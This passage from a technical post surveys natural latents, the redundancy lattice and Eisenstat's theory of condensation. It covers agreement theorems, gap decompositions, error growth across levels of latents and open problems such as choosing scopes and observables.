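2. Prefer latents with more groups and smaller groups, since these are easier to recover. Daniel C expects that combining this preference with mediation would give a definition of Pareto-optimal natural latents.
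3. Add the latents to the list of observables and repeat, so that new latents can be functions of earlier ones.

The possible labels form the redundancy lattice, which Williams and Beer (2010) introduced in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* to study the information that several sources provide about a target.

When every latent is exact, the variable T produced by the third step was already recoverable from X₁, because T is a function of G₁ and G₁ is a function of X₁. The second level is still useful because T mediates at that level, and because lower-level latents can make higher-level ones easier to compute.

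Working upwards can also miss information. Suppose N₁ and N₃ are the same bit. G₁ does not contain it because X₂ lacks it, and G₂ does not contain it because X₄ lacks it. A second level built only on G₁ and G₂ cannot recover it, but the lattice over the original observables represents it at {1}{3}.

Daniel C's proposal does not include a proof that a good set of latents exists, or that two people would find the same set. Williams and Beer, who originally used the lattice, wanted to assign each label an amount of information so that the amounts add up to the total. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that no such assignment can work for every system with three or more sources. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives the example of two independent fair bits and a third that records whether they differ. Each bit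 is recoverable from itself or from the other two together, so three labels receive 1 bit each, but the three bits contain only 2 bits of information. Daniel C's proposal uses the labels only to organise latents, so it does not need the amounts to add up. But this means we cannot add up the latents' entropies to check whether we have missed any shared information.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (*Condensation: a theory of concepts*, 2025) attaches each latent to a single group of observables, called its scope. Jeremy Gillen and Daniel C relate the theory to natural latents in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026).

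A condensation has one latent Λ_S for every non-empty group S of observables, though most of these latents can be constant. The latents whose groups S include Xᵢ must together determine Xᵢ exactly.

In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. A good set of notebooks keeps the total text fetched small for every combination of questions.

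For a group Q of observables, Eisenstat's conditioned score is

score(Q) = Σ H(Λ_S | all latents with scopes strictly larger than S and containing it),

where the sum runs over every scope S that overlaps Q. The conditioning reflects the fact that whoever fetches a specific notebook also fetches the more general ones that help to interpret it. The score is never less than H(X_Q), the entropy of the observables in Q. A condensation is perfect if its score equals this entropy for every Q, and ε-approximate if the difference, or gap, is at most ε.

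Here are the scores, in bits, for four ways to organise the bits in the example. In every case, the private part of each observable has its own latent.

| Observables in Q | H(X_Q) | T, U and V at their own scopes | (T,U,V) at the top | G₁ and G₂ only | No shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| X₁, X₂ | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| X₁, X₃ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| All four | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 12 |

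Only the first arrangement is perfect. Putting all the shared bits at the top makes us read V even when a question involves only X₁. With G₁ and G₂ but nothing above them, we read T twice whenever a question involves both pairs.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) shows that a latent can also have the right content but the wrong scope. In its example, three words share a one-bit topic. If the topic's scope includes only the second and third words, the first word's latent must contain a second copy of the topic. Answering any question about the first word and at least one other then requires an extra bit.

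### Natural latents as a special case

*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* shows that the gap has two parts. The first is a KL divergence that measures how far the latents are from depending on each other only through latents with larger scopes. The second is the conditional entropy of the relevant latents given X_Q.

To turn a natural latent Λ into a condensation, we give it the scope of all the observables, give each Xᵢ its own latent equal to Xᵢ, and leave the rest constant. The gap becomes

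gap(Q) = TC(X_Q|Λ) + H(Λ|X_Q),

which is a mediation error plus a deterministic redundancy error. If each error of Λ is at most ε under strong redundancy, every gap is at most 2ε, the doubling that Gillen and Daniel C find.

For two observables and a latent that is a function of them, the three gaps equal the three deterministic errors. Lorell's theorem therefore implies that if a pair has a stochastic natural latent with total error s, it also has a condensation whose three gaps add up to at most C·s.

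In the other direction, Gillen and Daniel C start with an ε-approximate condensation, choose any group of observables, and bundle all the latents whose scopes include at least two members of the group. This bundle is a natural latent over the group under weak redundancy, with each error at most ε. In the example, the bundle for all four observables is (T,U,V).

One way to get strong redundancy is to keep only the latents whose scopes include the whole group. Each observable in the group determines these latents to within ε. If the latents leave δ bits of the bundle unknown and the group has k members, the mediation error is at most ε + kδ. For X₁ and X₂, δ is zero and we get (T,U) exactly. For all four observables, T leaves U and V unknown, so δ is 2 bits and the bound is useless.

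### When two condensations agree

Eisenstat proved that if two perfect condensations have the same observables, then for any scope S, the latents in either one whose scopes contain S (including S itself) together determine the latents in the other whose scopes contain S.

Individual latents need not match. In the example, we could replace U with a bit U′ that records whether T and U differ. The condensation would still be perfect, and (T,U′) determines (T,U), but U′ alone is independent of U.

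For approximate condensations, we can get a bound from the inequality for mediators and redunds. Suppose two condensations have every gap at most ε, and let S contain X₁ and X₂. X₁ determines the first condensation's collection for S to within ε, and so does X₂. In the second condensation, the latents that involve X₁ determine X₁, and those that involve X₂ determine X₂. These two sets of latents are independent, to within ε, given the latents they have in common, which are the second condensation's collection for S. The inequality then gives

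H(first collection | second collection) ≤ 3ε.

Each additional observable in S adds at most 2ε, so the bound for a scope of k observables is (2k − 1)ε. If the gaps are 0.01 bits, two condensations of four observables agree on the top latent to within 0.07 bits.

Eisenstat's approximate theorem is more flexible because it allows a comparison with a somewhat larger collection from the second condensation, in case information has leaked into neighbouring scopes. Its error bound adds the conditional mutual informations between sets of latents to the uncertainty left after reconstruction from various groups of observables.

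These theorems compare good condensations but do not guarantee that one exists. Demski notes that some observables have none, even approximately, because interaction information can be negative. The two fair bits and their difference are an example. Adding the scores of the three single bits, subtracting the scores of the three pairs, and adding the score of all three bits cancels every latent except the top one. The result is the top latent's entropy, which cannot be negative. The same combination of the observables' entropies is 3 − 6 + 2 = −1. The gaps between score and entropy for the single bits and for all three together must therefore total at least 1 bit, so at least one of these four gaps is 0.25 bits or more.

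### Latents that need many observables

A small gap requires each observable to nearly determine every latent whose scope includes it. This rules out the bias of a coin if the observables are single tosses. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, therefore defines a weaker property called almost perfect condensation. It has three conditions:

- *Size:* few of the latents are non-constant.
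- *Reconstruction:* we can nearly recover a latent from any group of observables that includes more than a set number of members of its scope.
- *Markov:* take two sets of latents, each of which includes every latent above its members. The two sets are nearly independent given the latents they share.

Eisenstat's example has a collection of dice, each with its own random bias. Each observation is the sum from rolling two of the dice once. A single sum is not enough to determine a die's bias, but many sums involving that die can be.

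If any two scopes also differ by enough observables, Eisenstat expects the latents of two such condensations to match one to one. Without that separation, a small set of latents in one condensation should determine each latent in the other. The post describes these results informally, without theorem statements or proofs.

*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* proves that small gaps imply the reconstruction and Markov conditions. Its proof of the converse assumes a stronger reconstruction condition, and the resulting bound sums the Markov errors of all but one of the relevant latents.

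Separating the scopes is difficult when structure exists at every scale. For example, we want to recover a tree's overall shape from a picture even without looking at one of its branches. This is easy if the branch covers only a small part of the tree, but harder if it is a large limb.

A random walk is a simpler test case. We can divide the time span in two, divide each half again, and so on, using the walk's position at each cut as a latent. The Markov condition then holds exactly, no matter where we make the cuts. Two people who cut at different times get different latents, and Eisenstat expects a few of one person's latents to nearly determine each of the other's. Whether a stronger correspondence is possible remains open, as does the extension to the Ising model of magnetism near its critical temperature.

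### How errors pass from one level to the next

When we build latents level by level, their errors, measured as conditional entropies, add up. If X₁ determines G₁ to within ε and G₁ determines a second-level latent L to within ε, then X₁ determines L to within 2ε. After k levels, the redundancy error relative to the original observables is at most kε.

The bound can grow much faster if we start with stochastic latents. Before moving up a level, we can use the theorem in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* to replace each stochastic latent with a function, which may multiply its total error by C. These functions are the observables for the next level. If all we know about the next stochastic latent is that its error is no larger than the error we just produced, we have to multiply by C again. An initial error s then gives a bound of C^k·s after k levels.

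The table compares the two kinds of growth for s = 0.001 bits. The first column of errors assumes we have checked that, at every level, some stochastic latent has a total error of at most 0.001 bits.

| Level | Errors add, C = 7 | Errors multiply, C = 2 | Errors multiply, C = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.016 | 2.4 |

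With C = 7, the multiplied bound is too loose by the fourth level to constrain a one-bit latent. To keep the bound below 0.1 bits at that level, we would need an initial error of about 0.00004 bits. The actual errors may be much smaller than these upper limits, so it is worth calculating them directly at each level instead of carrying a bound forward.

Condensation avoids repeated conversion by measuring every latent against the original observables. Its agreement bound grows with the size of the scope, not exponentially with the number of levels. The difficulty is finding a condensation with small gaps.

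### Too many groups, and a choice of observables

Four observables have 15 possible scopes, and 24 observables have nearly 17 million. The redundancy lattice grows even faster. *Shaking the causal tree* (2022) gives its size as 166 labels for four observables and 7,579 for five, and for six there are more than 7.8 million. Kirchner points out that Eisenstat's paper describes what a good condensation looks like but gives no algorithm for finding one. For text, Kirchner suggests considering only scopes that match grammatical units, such as phrases and clauses.

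Fixed scopes are also awkward if the pattern of sharing changes. For example, a fair coin could determine whether X₁ copies X₂ or X₃. Daniel C suggests measuring a Bayes net's error separately for each value of such a controlling variable. Further variables could then control the relationships among the controlling variables, which would give another kind of level, but this too is only a proposal.

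Both approaches also take the list of observables as given. In Demski's view, dividing the data into variables already imposes some concepts on it, so it is better to think of the observables as questions someone wants to answer. In the earlier example of four bits with an even number of ones, Alice's and Bob's groupings each give a perfect condensation, but the two top latents are independent. The agreement theorem does not apply because the two condensations have different observables.
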